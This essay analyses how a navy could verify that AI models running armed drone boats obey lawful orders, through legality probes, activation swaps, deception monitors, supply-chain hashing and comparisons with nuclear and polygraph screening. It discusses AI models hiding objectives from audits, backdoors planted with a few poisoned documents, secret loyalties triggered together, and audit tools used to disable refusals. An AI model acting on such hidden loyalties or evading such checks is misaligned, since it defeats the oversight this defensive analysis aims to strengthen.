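No published study seems to have examined how a model represents the legality of a military order. The closest work is on trade secret cases. In *Where Do Legal Factors Live in LLMs?*, Zhang and Ashley (2026) trained probes for 26 fact patterns that matter in these cases, such as whether a company took security measures. Every probe had an AUROC of at least 0.998 in all three small models they studied.

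A classifier that counted words and word pairs did almost as well as the probes, which may therefore have picked up vocabulary rather than legal meaning. Zhang and Ashley didn't test whether changing these representations changed a model's behavior. In the smallest model, the same sparse autoencoder feature was the best single indicator both that somebody *could* have reverse-engineered a product and that somebody *had*. If a model in the strait similarly confused ships that could be carrying troops with ships that are, the error might determine whether the boats fire. Zhang and Ashley recommend testing probes on passages that change the legal facts but keep the wording as similar as possible.

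### A paired-orders inspection

The navy could apply this advice to orders. Suppose an exercise puts two groups in the water, a crew whose ship has sunk and a team of enemy divers carrying mines toward the harbor. One group is north of the boats and the other is south, and the order is always to fire on the group to the north. The order is lawful in the version where the divers are to the north and clearly unlawful in the version where the shipwrecked crew is. Both versions contain the same words, so a classifier that only counts words can't tell them apart. The engineers write 500 pairs, some about other rules, such as those that protect surrendering crews and hospital ships.

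Researchers first measure how often the model refuses lawful and unlawful orders. Suppose it refuses 90 percent of the unlawful orders and 10 percent of the lawful ones. That difference alone rules out a general aversion to violence as the explanation, because such an aversion would produce about the same refusal rate for both.

Next, they train a probe on some of the pairs to tell lawful orders from unlawful ones, and test it on the rest. They use activations from the end of the order, before the model starts reasoning about its reply, to reduce the risk that the probe learns to detect refusal instead. If the probe does well, the model's activations contain information that distinguishes lawful orders from unlawful ones.

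The engineers then test whether the model uses it. Let *s* be the probe's direction, scaled to length 1, and let *h*ᵤ and *h*ₗ be the activations for the unlawful and lawful versions of an order. They replace *h*ₗ with

*h*ₗ + (*s*·*h*ᵤ − *s*·*h*ₗ)*s*.

Researchers give a lawful order the legality reading of a matching unlawful order, and vice versa, leaving the rest of the activations unchanged. Suppose refusals of lawful orders rise from 10 to 60 percent, and refusals of unlawful ones fall from 90 to 50 percent. The average change is 45 percentage points, or 56 percent of the original 80-point difference. If swaps along random directions do almost nothing, the legality reading causes a good part of the model's refusals. The other 44 percent of the difference comes from something the legality direction doesn't capture.

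The direction might still represent refusal rather than legal judgment. To check, the engineers can use the reversed question from Zhao and colleagues, asking the model whether the order is unlawful, so that "Certainly" means it is. If the swap changes this answer too, the direction probably affects the model's legal judgment. The engineers should also include pairs in which nobody would ever learn of a violation, to check that the model doesn't obey the law only when it might be caught.

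If the probe is accurate but the swap has no effect, the model may be refusing for some other reason. The engineers may also have chosen a direction that works for prediction but has little effect on the model's behavior, as happened with Llama, so they should try other directions before concluding that the problem lies in the model.

A good result would show that, on orders like these, the model uses the legally relevant fact to tell lawful orders from unlawful ones, and that this distinction helps cause its refusals. That is better evidence than a refusal rate alone. It would be weaker evidence about orders outside the set, because the legality direction might not work the same way there. The engineers could test this by learning the direction from all the pairs except those about hospital ships, then trying it on the hospital ship pairs.

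The results of Shih and colleagues give reason to doubt that the swap would work on a left-out rule. An authority direction learned from questions about colors closed only 9 percent of the gap on questions about materials, compared with 57 percent for a direction learned on materials. In another experiment, which used facts about states and countries, a direction learned on one subject detected authority almost perfectly on the other, but changing it at any single layer barely affected the answers. The boats' model might likewise represent an unfamiliar order as unlawful without this having much effect on whether it fires. But if the swap kept working on one left-out rule after another, the navy would have some reason to expect it to work on the next.

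Even then, every pair states the decisive fact, but a model ordered to fire on the column has to work out whether the ships are neutral. The engineers could add a third version of each exercise, in which the sensor readings don't make clear who is in the water to the north. The navy would have to decide how much doubt should make the boats hold fire before it could grade the model's response.

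## How much assurance a commander would need

How much doubt should make the boats hold fire depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. American nuclear weapons engineers have had numerical limits to meet since 1968. Officials who certify people for nuclear duty have no such limits, and neither do those who approve autonomous weapons.

### One in a billion

The Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon System Safety Program Manual* (2014) limits the chance that a malfunctioning component will set off a nuclear warhead. The limit is one in a billion over the warhead's lifetime in ordinary storage and handling, and one in a million in a crash, fire or other accident.

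The limits loosen as the weapon gets closer to use. After a missile launches, the chance that its warhead explodes before the final arming signal can be up to one in 10,000. After a bomb receives its pre-arm signal, the limit on an early explosion that would endanger the aircraft is one in 1,000. The looser limits presumably reflect the always/never dilemma.

An early Pentagon study set limits on the risk of accidental nuclear explosions by assuming that the public would accept them about as often as major natural disasters. According to Weaver's *One in a Million, Given the Accident*, the study recommended at most one chance in 100,000 per year for hydrogen bombs and one in 125 for atomic bombs. Others then calculated the risk in incompatible ways, often without making clear whether a figure covered one weapon or all of them, or a year or a lifetime. Carl Walske, a Pentagon official, settled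 the matter in 1968 with essentially the limits in force today. A navy would also have to choose an acceptable failure rate for the boats and decide whether it applies to each boat or all of them, and over what period. A limit of one failure per 1,000 orders would allow five failures in a war with 5,000 orders.

Testing couldn't show that a weapon met Walske's limits. Weaver, an engineer at Sandia National Laboratories, explains that too few weapons had been in accidents for the statistics to be very informative. When Sandia's safety group burned and crushed components, circuit boards melted and shorted, and switches closed that should have stayed open. The group therefore proposed designs whose safety didn't depend on predicting every accident. In these designs, barriers keep stray electrical energy away from the detonators. A "strong link" is a switch that passes the arming signal only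 after it receives a pattern that an accident is extremely unlikely to produce. A "weak link" is a vital part that fails early in a fire, so the weapon stops working before the barriers fail.

A weapon contains several of these safety subsystems. If three of them each fail once in 1,000 accidents and the failures are independent, all three fail together once in a billion accidents. Independence is hard to ensure. When a bomber broke apart over Goldsboro, North Carolina, in 1961, the breakup and fall damaged or activated three of the four safety mechanisms on one of its bombs, and a single switch prevented the explosion.

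Walske's limits also cover only malfunctions, not a crew that deliberately arms a weapon without orders. For that case, the Department of Defense manual requires measures that prevent deliberate arming or launch except on proper orders, but it sets no numerical limit. This is the nuclear standard closest to the admiral's question of whether whoever controls the weapon will obey. Rowan adds in *A Perfect Record* that nuclear risk assessments may not adequately consider human error and judgment.

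### Screening people

The United States screens people who work with nuclear weapons through its Personnel Reliability Program. According to ClearanceJobs' *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program PRP Explained* (2025), a certifying official reviews each candidate's security investigation, personnel file and health records, and interviews the candidate. Everyone in the program is subject to drug testing, and people in certain nuclear command posts may also have to take random polygraph tests. After certification, the official and others must keep observing the person's behavior.

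The program screens officers for signs of trouble and continues to monitor them, but nobody claims that this makes an officer 99.9999 percent reliable. The two-person rule exists partly because the program is expected to miss some signs.

Auditing the model in port resembles the initial screening of missile officers, and running a probe on it aboard the boats resembles the continuing observation. But officials watch a missile officer at work for years, and they know from experience how drinking, debt or a bad divorce can affect judgment. Nobody has comparable experience with what an odd feature in a model's activations leads it to do.

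### What American policy asks of autonomous weapons

The main American policy on autonomous weapons is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires realistic testing that provides "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will work as expected against an enemy who adapts, and that it is robust enough to minimize failures and their consequences. Testing must provide the same confidence that the weapon will complete attacks within a time and area consistent with its commander's intentions, and otherwise break off or ask an operator for input.

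The directive defines "minimize" as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still meeting the mission's objectives. It rules out reading the word as the lowest possible risk, which a weapon could achieve by never firing. The definition therefore covers both sides of the always/never dilemma, but it doesn't specify the acceptable level. The directive makes an under secretary responsible for overseeing the establishment of minimum thresholds of risk and reliability, but doesn't specify any itself.

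Three senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. They must review a weapon again if its algorithms, missions or expected enemy countermeasures change substantially. The deputy secretary can waive the review when the military need is urgent. Congress must now be told of any waiver, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). Commanders must also be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* points out that this phrase has no agreed definition.

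In June 2026, President Trump added a broader requirement. Under the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), all AI that national security agencies adopt must be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and must operate within the law. The memorandum defines the four terms roughly as follows:

| Term | Definition | What it would mean in the strait |
|---|---|---|
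| Reliable | Performs as required, without failure, under given conditions | The boats obey in situations like the exercises |
| Robust | Maintains a level of performance in varied circumstances, including outside intended conditions | The boats still obey after three days of jamming |
| Steerable | People can shape its internal behavior to pursue given objectives | Training can make the model obey headquarters |
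| Controllable | People can monitor it and correct it as needed | Headquarters can see what the boats are doing and stop them |

Robustness is the property the admiral most needs evidence of and the hardest to show with tests in port. Controllability is lost when the link fails, unless something on board can make corrections. The definition of steerability is unusual because it refers to *internal* behavior, so evidence from inside the model seems relevant. Steerability in this sense is much broader than adding a direction to activations, since ordinary training also shapes internal behavior. But the definition leaves out whose objectives they are, so a model that a contractor had secretly made loyal to a tanker company would still count as very steerable.

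The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* calls this standard precise, and the definitions are fairly precise. But they don't specify how reliable or robust a system has to be, so a tester couldn't use them to pass or fail the boats.

The missing numbers could appear in later documents. The memorandum, which CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* dates to June 5, gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09, so the update was due on September 3. No public version seems to have appeared by early December, so the 2023 text is still the one to use. Standardized testing methods were due a month after the updated directive, though the agencies may not publish them.

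Congress may add requirements. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes a draft defense bill that would require ways to stop an autonomous weapon, records of how it selected its targets, and a repository of failures and near misses. The repository might be the most useful part for audits, because its data would begin to replace guesses about how often military models go wrong, such as the 5 percent used in earlier examples.

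### The polygraph as a precedent

States have tried before to judge people's loyalty by measuring their internal responses. A polygraph records physiological responses, such as pulse and breathing, while an examiner asks questions. American agencies have used it for decades to look for spies among their employees. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) assessed whether it works.

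The report gives the example of an agency that tests 10,000 employees, ten of whom are spies. It assumes the test has an accuracy of 0.90, measured in the same way as a probe's AUROC. The committee that wrote the report expected real polygraph screening to be less accurate. Its chair, the statistician Stephen Fienberg (2002), described the agency's choice in *The Polygraph and Lie Detection*, a statement given at the report's release. If the agency sets the test to catch eight of the spies, about 1,600 people fail, nearly all of them innocent. If it sets the test so that only about 40 innocent people fail, it catches two spies and misses eight. The committee considered both outcomes unacceptable.

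The National Research Council found that the number of false alarms per spy depends far more on how rare spies are than on the test's threshold or accuracy. In a criminal investigation where half the suspects are guilty, even a test with an accuracy of 0.80 can be useful. If it catches half of the guilty, about 81 percent of the people it flags are guilty.

The report's conclusions apply to any test of similar accuracy, including today's deception probes. On the eight models with hidden goals described earlier, the large FIBS probe had a median AUROC of about 0.9 and a median recall of 40 percent at a 2 percent false positive rate. Under the report's simple statistical model, a test with an accuracy of 0.90 would also catch about 40 percent of spies at that false positive rate. One of the best current probes thus typically performs about as well as a polygraph would if optimistic estimates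 of its accuracy are right.

Polygraphs and probes also have similar gaps in their evidence. Fienberg's committee found almost no research on the polygraph's accuracy in realistic screening, no studies of actual spies, and very little on whether people could beat an experienced examiner. Researchers have tested probes mostly on model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to misbehave, and few people have tried hard to beat the probes.

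But the navy would have some advantages over the agency. It can question a model as often as it likes without the model retaining anything from earlier attempts. If every boat runs the same model, the navy also has only one model to screen, rather than 10,000 employees, and a false alarm leads to an investigation and some delay instead of ending 1,600 careers. In port, it can therefore set a threshold that flags the model on much weaker evidence than an agency could use to flag its staff.

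The committee feared that agencies would trust the polygraph too much and neglect other protections, and its warning probably applies in full to interpretability. The Energy Department, which had sponsored the study, later narrowed its polygraph program from more than 20,000 employees to between 2,000 and 2,500, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*. Polygraphs are still used for some nuclear posts as one check among several, which seems a sensible role for a test of this quality.

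### How far the best results fall short

Audit results and nuclear limits are in different units, but Bayes' rule can make them more comparable. Suppose again that a model has a 5 percent chance of a hidden flaw before anyone inspects it. The table shows the chance that remains after a clean result from some of the best methods so far, and how many times larger that chance is than one in a million. Where nobody has measured a method's false alarm rate, the table assumes it is zero.

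| Method | Flaws missed | Chance of a flaw after a clean result | Multiple of one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| FIBS probe, easiest of eight hidden goals | 6% | 1 in 311 | 3,200 |
| Microsoft's backdoor scanner, small models | 12% | 1 in 157 | 6,400 |
| Best AuditBench tool, all models | 42% | 1 in 46 | 22,000 |
| FIBS probe, median of eight hidden goals | 60% | 1 in 32 | 31,000 |
| Best AuditBench tool, models trained on demonstrations | 69% | 1 in 29 | 35,000 |
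| Natural language autoencoder, one run without training data | 85% | 1 in 23 | 43,000 |

None of these results meets even the loosest of the nuclear limits, one in 1,000. The result in the first row also depends on the auditors asking about the right goal.

The comparison makes the audits look worse than it should in one way, because a hidden flaw, such as loyalty to a tanker company, might never lead to a wrongful attack. If one flaw in 100 did so during a deployment, the best result in the table would leave a risk of about one in 31,000. The boats also can't cause anything like a nuclear explosion, so a navy that based its limit on how bad an accident would be, as the early Pentagon study did, might reasonably accept a looser one.

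In other ways the table is too favorable, because researchers planted almost all the flaws it covers and it leaves out sincere misunderstandings of the law.

Combining methods would help, but only to the extent that they miss different flaws. Sandia's engineers had a physical basis for expecting a barrier and a weak link to fail from different causes, and even they find independence harder to achieve as designs become more complex. Auditors do not yet have a comparable basis for expecting their methods to miss different flaws.

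### A hundred orders

If a monitor runs during the war, the chance of at least one false alarm grows with each order it checks. Suppose it checks the model's decision on each of 100 valid orders and halts the boats if it detects deception. With a false positive rate of 1 percent and independent errors, the chance of at least one wrongful halt is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 percent.

Getting that chance down to 5 percent would require a false positive rate of about one in 2,000. Under the 3/*n* rule, showing that the monitor was this good would take about 6,000 sound decisions without a false alarm, which is feasible, at least with simulated orders.

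The navy could instead raise the threshold at which the monitor halts the boats, but the monitor would then catch less. The AgentDecept probe for false statements, tested on 37 deceptive runs, gives an idea of how much less.

| False positive rate | Deceptive runs caught | Wrongful halts expected in 100 sound orders | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 37 of 37 | 5 | 99% |
| 2% | 21 of 37 | 2 | 87% |
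| 1% | 7 of 37 | 1 | 63% |

This somewhat overstates the probe's performance, because its recall was measured over whole runs, not single decisions. Even so, choosing a threshold raises the always/never dilemma again. A threshold low enough to guard against wrongful attacks will almost certainly stop a rightful one, while a threshold high enough to let the boats fight will miss most of the deception that the navy installed the monitor to catch.

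A better probe would ease the choice without removing it. The navy would still have to decide how much worse it is to fire wrongly than to hold fire wrongly. Suppose the model is deceptive about one order in 1,000, and the monitor runs at the 2 percent rate. When it raises an alarm, the chance that the alarm is real is

(0.001 × 0.57) / (0.001 × 0.57 + 0.999 × 0.02) ≈ 0.028,

or about one in 36. Halting on every alarm would then make sense only if a wrongful attack were at least 35 times as bad as a wrongful halt. For ships that may belong to a neutral country, it might well be. If headquarters had expected an invasion fleet that morning, perhaps not.

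Engineers can calculate the ratio of 35, but they have no special authority to decide whether it is acceptable. The National Research Council reached the same conclusion about the polygraph and recommended that elected officials or people they designate make such tradeoffs. The navy could also follow the nuclear manual and set different thresholds for different stages, low in peacetime and higher once war has begun, but this would give an enemy a reason to attack before the threshold changed.

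### One flaw in every boat

All of these figures change if the errors are correlated. Suppose a monitor on each of the twelve boats checks the same order to fire on the column, and each has a 1 percent chance of wrongly halting its boat. The navy needs at least eight boats to stop the column, so it fails if five or more halt. If the errors are independent, the chance of failure is about one in 13 million. If the boats receive the same inputs and the monitors all err together, the chance is one in 100.

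A hidden loyalty makes the risk more serious still, because every drone running the model would share it. In a force of 10,000 people who each have a one in 1,000 chance of being disloyal, the expected number of disloyal members is ten. The actual number will usually be between four and sixteen, scattered through the ranks, and most of their comrades will oppose them. A force of 10,000 drones running one model with a one in 1,000 chance of a secret loyalty has the same expected number, but either all of the drones will be disloyal or none will.

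Copies that share the flaw may not all act on it at once, because drones see different things. A loyalty to a tanker company, for example, affects only the drones near its tankers. But a saboteur could make the copies act together by choosing a trigger that the whole force will experience at the same time, such as the loss of the link to headquarters. Even ten human spies would find that kind of coordination difficult.

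Shared weights have some compensating benefits. The navy can spend its whole screening budget on one model, whereas an agency has to spread its budget over 10,000 people. If the navy finds a flaw, it can correct every copy with one update. A thorough audit is therefore far more worthwhile for a model than for any single officer, but it also has to be far better, because every copy would share any flaw it missed and none could limit the damage.

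Buying several models would reduce the chance that every boat is disloyal. NSPM-11 calls for agencies to use multiple suppliers and criticizes dependence on single vendors, but its aim is to keep access to the technology. Suppose three suppliers each provide the model for four of the twelve boats, and each model independently has a one in 1,000 chance of a planted loyalty. The chance that all twelve boats are disloyal falls from one in 1,000 to one in a billion. The chance that at least four are disloyal roughly triples, to three in 1,000, because a saboteur would need to infiltrate only one of the three companies.

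Planted loyalties are plausibly independent across the three models, since a tanker company that bribes one contractor hasn't bribed the others. Independence is much less plausible for unintended errors, because suppliers train their models on a lot of the same text. If most writing about blockades misrepresents neutral rights, all three models may learn the same mistake.

### Whether people would pass

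A fair objection is that armed forces have never held people to a limit anywhere near one in a million. The nuclear limits don't cover people's actions, and the history of nuclear accidents suggests why. Weaver mentions that crew members could flip a bomb's arming switch by bumping it or playing with it when bored. In 1980, a repairman dropped a wrench socket in a Titan missile silo, which punctured a fuel tank and led to an explosion. Soldiers also panic, desert and misread orders, and some commit crimes. If a model did better than the average crew in every exercise, refusing to use it because of a one in 300 chance of a hidden flaw could get people killed.

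William Boothby, a retired Royal Air Force lawyer, compares human and AI errors in the Lieber Institute's *AI, the Box, and the Black* (2026). He grants that people make mistakes, and probably more as war speeds up, but thinks their errors are easier to identify, understand and learn from than an AI's. It may be impossible to find out in time what went wrong with an AI.

This argument is only partly convincing. Engineers can rerun a model on the exact inputs that led to a mistake, which they can't do with an officer, and interpretability tools have already helped trace at least one sincere failure to faulty training data. Investigators may well end up understanding a model's mistake better than a person's. "In time" is the stronger part of the argument, because a diagnosis made after a ship has sunk comes too late to save it.

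A navy can function with officers who are much less than 99.9999 percent reliable because it can contain one officer's failure. When a captain refuses an order, the admiral loses one ship and can send another. When a captain fires without orders, other captains can see it and hold back. A force that runs all its boats on one model may lose them all to the same flaw within minutes, before anyone has worked out that the first one misbehaved. That is comparable to a mutiny of the whole fleet, not one officer's disobedience. So a model can be more reliable than the average officer and still leave the navy at greater risk of losing control of its force.

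The objection does succeed against demanding a single, nearly perfect standard. Boothby expects states to treat trustworthiness as a matter of degree and to set different thresholds for different uses. A decision to use a nuclear weapon might require complete confidence, other uses of force might require a high level, and many other military uses might require considerably less.

### Tasks that current evidence might support

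Directive 3000.09 already makes distinctions that could help decide how much assurance a commander needs. It doesn't apply to unarmed platforms. It also exempts some defensive weapons from senior review, such as those that protect crewed ships against sudden missile attacks, if they target only equipment and an operator can intervene. In tasks like these, a hidden flaw would usually do limited damage, and a person could often correct it.

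The navy could reasonably use a model with a clean audit and a good test record to search for mines or track ships from unarmed boats. An enemy could still benefit if the model left certain ships out of its reports, so the navy should compare those reports with other sources. A probe could help decide which reports to check. Suppose the boats send 1,000 reports in a month, ten of which are false and contradict what the model detected. A probe with 40 percent recall and a 2 percent false positive rate would flag about four of those and 20 of the others. An officer could check all 24 in a day or two. The probe is much better used this way than to halt boats during a battle, because a false alarm takes only an hour of somebody's time.

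Like the polygraph, internal evidence is more useful for investigations than for screening, because a problem is more likely once there is a reason to investigate. If two boats have disobeyed an order to stop, the chance of a serious flaw is higher than 5 percent. A probe or audit that would be weak evidence about a model with no known failures could then help show whether the boats misinterpreted the order or interpreted it correctly and didn't follow it.

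Armed boats are a harder case. While the communications link is up, a person could approve each attack, with the monitor's warnings on the screen. The navy could also fit a mechanical lock that prevents the guns from firing outside a set area, whatever the model decides. Like a strong link, the lock would work without anyone understanding the model. If the lock failed once in 1,000 times, independently of the model, the one in 311 chance of a hidden flaw would become about a one in 311,000 chance that the model was flawed and could also fire outside the area.

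Inside the area, the lock wouldn't help because it can't distinguish an invasion force from neutral merchant ships. If the boats lose the link there, the current evidence supports ordering them to stop attacking and return to port, or at most to defend themselves against incoming missiles and drones. The admiral would have to accept that jamming alone could open the strait.

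## Who inspects, and whether the inspected model is the one in the field

Better audits might eventually let the navy relax that order, but someone has to be able to do them. An auditor needs the model's weights, a way to record its activations, and preferably the training data, all of which usually belong to the company that built the model. The company could do the audit itself, as Anthropic does before it releases a model, but that might reassure the navy only about accidents and not about the company itself.

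The navy could choose a model whose weights anyone can download, but developers who publish weights seldom publish the training data. In the 2025 auditing game, the only team that failed was the one without the training data.

### What outside evaluators can see

Outside evaluators can usually question a model but not examine its internals. Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* that this access is no longer enough to verify what governments ask for. Rules adopted since 2019 increasingly call for evidence that a model has no hidden objectives. Behavioral tests can't provide that evidence, because a model that hides an objective throughout the tests produces the same record as a model that never had one.

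Seth and Sankarapu compared the access that each of 21 laws, guidelines and other frameworks seems to assume with the access independent evaluators normally get. They call the difference the audit gap. Of their seven main examples, only California's SB-53 got the worst rating, because companies assess their own catastrophic risks and evaluators lack the access to check the results. Singapore's testing scheme did best because it breaks many of its principles into claims that behavioral tests can check.

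These ratings are rough. Seth and Sankarapu checked only four of the 21 against the original text, and they acknowledge that a company can often comply by documenting its own procedures, so "demand" may be too strong. Both work at Lexsi Labs, an AI company that might benefit if regulators asked for more technical evidence. But their point about hidden objectives doesn't depend on the ratings, and Lamerton and Roger's experiment with narrow loyalties supports it.

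Seth and Sankarapu propose a voluntary trial. A company would make a specific claim, such as that its model refuses to help with biological weapons. It would support the claim with a probe, with an experiment that switches off the components behind the refusal, and with a comparison of the model before and after safety training. An outside verifier would repeat these tests in a secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer that runs agreed code and releases only the results, so the company could keep its weights secret. The verifier would set minimum scores in advance and publish the outcome whether or not the model met them. Seth and Sankarapu think enclaves can already handle probes and smaller experiments on models with 7 to 70 billion weights, but not yet the full procedure on models with more than about 400 billion.

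This design would suit a claim such as "the boats cease fire when headquarters orders it". It is less suited to the problem that Seth and Sankarapu started with, because the verifier must be able to check the claim on a set of examples, and nobody has a set that would establish the absence of hidden objectives. The probe's minimum score, an AUROC of 0.95, is also too lenient for a navy. A probe could meet it and still detect none of the positive cases at a 1 percent false positive rate.

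### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In 2026, a dispute over whether the military could trust a model's developer reached the American courts. Defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon wanted a contract that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, which it thought Claude could not carry out reliably. After Anthropic refused a final demand, on February 27 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products. Days later, Hegseth formally designated the company a supply-chain risk under two laws.

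The narrower law concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a national security system. On August 27, 2026, Judge Rita Lin of the Northern District of California ruled in *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* that Anthropic's open insistence on contract terms didn't fit this definition, and that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its speech. A Pentagon official had warned that Anthropic might disable Claude in the middle of an operation, but Anthropic showed with uncontradicted evidence that it can't access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has deployed it. The government then narrowed its concern to a future version that Anthropic might have "poisoned". It also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model, so its concern rested only on distrust of the company.

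The broader law covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product to deny or disrupt its use. On September 25, the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation under this law by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The majority pointed out that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, and that these had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority didn't doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but held that the law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the law targets deceptive and subversive acts, not a contractor that openly enforces its restrictions.

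The rulings conflict less than they seem, because the D.C. Circuit had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted on November 20 that it probably would, because the full court had reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. The designation under the broader law stands for now.

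### Whether an inspection could have settled it

The government could investigate some of its worries without looking inside Claude. For example, whether Anthropic can switch the model off remotely depends on network connections and access rights, which the Pentagon's own engineers can check.

Refusals are harder to assess. According to Lin's ruling, the Pentagon tests each new version of Claude on realistic prompts and compares its behavior with a baseline and with human responses. It could add the two disputed uses to these tests and count how often Claude refuses. That count can't show whether the values Anthropic trains into Claude would make it refuse a lawful order of a kind nobody had tested. Evidence from inside the model might help, and a paired-orders inspection could provide part of the answer. But the two sides also disagreed about who should decide how the military uses Claude,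 and no measurement of the model can resolve that.

Audits for hidden objectives are meant to address the worry about a poisoned update. They could have reduced that worry, but current methods miss too many flaws to remove it. Lin noted that many of the Pentagon's suppliers could slip an unwanted function into an update undetected. If so, the Pentagon has much the same reason to inspect the models that replace Claude.

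An audit of one version can't show how the company will change the next. At the appeal hearing, the government's lawyer warned of a "very real prospect of new red lines", as Axios reported in *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). The Pentagon could inspect each new version on arrival and so rely less on its opinion of the supplier, but it would still need to know that the version it inspected was the one in use.

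### From the training data to the boats

An audit is evidence about one set of weights. To apply it to the boats, the navy has to know where those weights came from and whether the boats are running them. Banerjee and Aarne describe precautions for each stage.

The developer first records where each piece of training data came from, when it was collected, and how it was filtered or changed, and keeps these records in storage that nobody can secretly rewrite. If another model wrote the text, the developer records which one, because a model can pass on a trait through text that seems unrelated to that trait. These records help investigators trace a problem, but they don't show that the data is clean.

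Filtering poisoned text out of the training data is difficult because an attacker needs so little of it. In an Anthropic experiment, 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models with up to 13 billion weights. Banerjee and Aarne extrapolate to a much larger model trained on 100 trillion tokens. The 250 documents contain about 287,000 tokens. If a filter catches 99.9 percent of poisoned text, the attacker needs a thousand times as much, or 287 million tokens, which is about 0.0003 percent of the training data.

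The developer must then protect the weights, because somebody with access could replace the file with a poisoned version that performs just as well. Banerjee and Aarne recommend saving signed copies throughout training and requiring several people to approve each deployment, which resembles the two-person rule for nuclear weapons.

When the auditors finish, they compute a *hash* of the weights, a short number calculated from the entire file. Changing even one weight produces a completely different hash. With a common 256-bit hash, the chance that a different file would match by accident is about one in 10⁷⁷. Each boat can recompute the hash before it leaves port and at intervals at sea, then compare it with the auditors' signed copy.

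This check is far more reliable than anything else in the audit, unless an attacker controls the boat's computer and makes it report the correct hash while running different weights. Banerjee and Aarne would therefore ideally have the hardware enforce the check. The navy should also hash the model's standing instructions, since an attacker could hide a backdoor's trigger there. If the navy compresses the model by rounding off its weights so that it fits on the boats, the auditors need to inspect the compressed version.

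Every update requires a new inspection. According to Lin's ruling, Anthropic can't update a Claude model like ordinary software and has to train a new model to replace it. If the navy itself fine-tunes the boats' model, that also produces new weights, which the old audit doesn't cover. Banerjee and Aarne recommend running automated black-box and white-box tests at every saved stage of training.

The risk accumulates with each update. Suppose each one has a 1 percent chance of introducing a hidden flaw, and the audit misses 42 percent of flaws. Over 12 updates, the chance that the boats run a flawed version at some point is 1 − (1 − 0.01 × 0.42)¹², or about 5 percent. The navy could update less often, but that would give the enemy longer to study each model. The D.C. Circuit majority made a similar point, writing that the Pentagon can't use AI systems that "remain trapped in amber".

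Banerjee and Aarne consider black-box tests insufficient for national security and want white-box checks combined with audits of the training data. White-box checks and data audits can catch different flaws. Some poisoned data gets past an AI filter even when defenders tell the filter exactly how the attack works. In other attacks, neither the trigger nor the bad behavior appears in the data, because the model infers both. A data audit would then find nothing, though the backdoor would still be in the weights. But if nobody stages the trigger in port, the activations may show no sign of it even when it is written out in the training data. In Lamerton and Roger's experiment, screening the training data worked better than questioning the model.

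Because even this combination may miss a flaw, Banerjee and Aarne would also monitor models in use and restrict what they can do. They recommend voluntary federal security standards, a center where companies and agencies share information about threats, and new research programs. They also want the government to organize exercises in which intelligence agencies test AI companies' security and private firms try to poison leading models. These exercises may be the most valuable recommendation for the navy, because they would measure how often audits miss flaws planted by skilled attackers.

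### When the auditor is also a model

No team of people can read millions of features, so AI systems already label features, question models and write audit reports. An AI auditor may share the flaw it is looking for. If it comes from the same company as the boats' model, a saboteur may have tampered with both. Models also write training data for other models, and Banerjee and Aarne warn that a compromised model could pass a secret loyalty to its successors through that data.

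Some interpretability tools have the same weakness. If the navy built a natural language autoencoder from copies of the boats' model, the copy that wrote the descriptions would start with any loyalty that model had.

Suppose an AI auditor misses 42 percent of the hidden loyalties it doesn't share and all of those it does. Suppose also that if the boats' model is disloyal, there is a 50 percent chance that the auditor shares its loyalty. The auditor would then miss a disloyal model 71 percent of the time (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.42). A clean audit would lower a 5 percent chance of disloyalty to 3.6 percent, compared with 2.2 percent if the auditor could not share the loyalty.

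Banerjee and Aarne suggest buying models from several developers and having them check each other's work, which should help more against planted loyalties than against shared mistakes. The navy could also test the auditor on copies of the boats' model that have known loyalties. An auditor loyal to a tanker company might correctly report every loyalty except loyalty to that company, so the test should include loyalties to the companies and governments most likely to have tampered with the auditor. People should recheck a random sample of the evidence, including evidence the auditor dismissed.

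### Loyalty to a faction

A government could use the same inspections to ensure that its weapons are loyal to the wrong people. If auditors can measure whether a model favors a tanker company, they can also measure whether it favors the president's party. A president who planned to stay in office illegally could reject every model that didn't favor the party. The paired-orders inspection might be even more useful to such a president, because it is meant to find the representation that makes a model refuse unlawful orders. Seth and Sankarapu warn that the techniques used to audit a model's refusals could help somebody find and disable them.

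The same danger exists inside companies. Banerjee and Aarne worry that executives could plant a loyalty to themselves in a model, since senior leaders can often override security controls and influence internal reviews. If the company were the only inspector of its own models, it could then certify the planted loyalty as harmless.

This is a reason not to let either the government or the company be the only inspector. A legislature could set the criteria by law and give its own inspectors the same access as the military's. Those inspectors should check for loyalty to the current leader as carefully as for loyalty to a foreign state. They could test whether the model is loyal to the office or to the person by staging an exercise in which a former president keeps sending orders with working codes.

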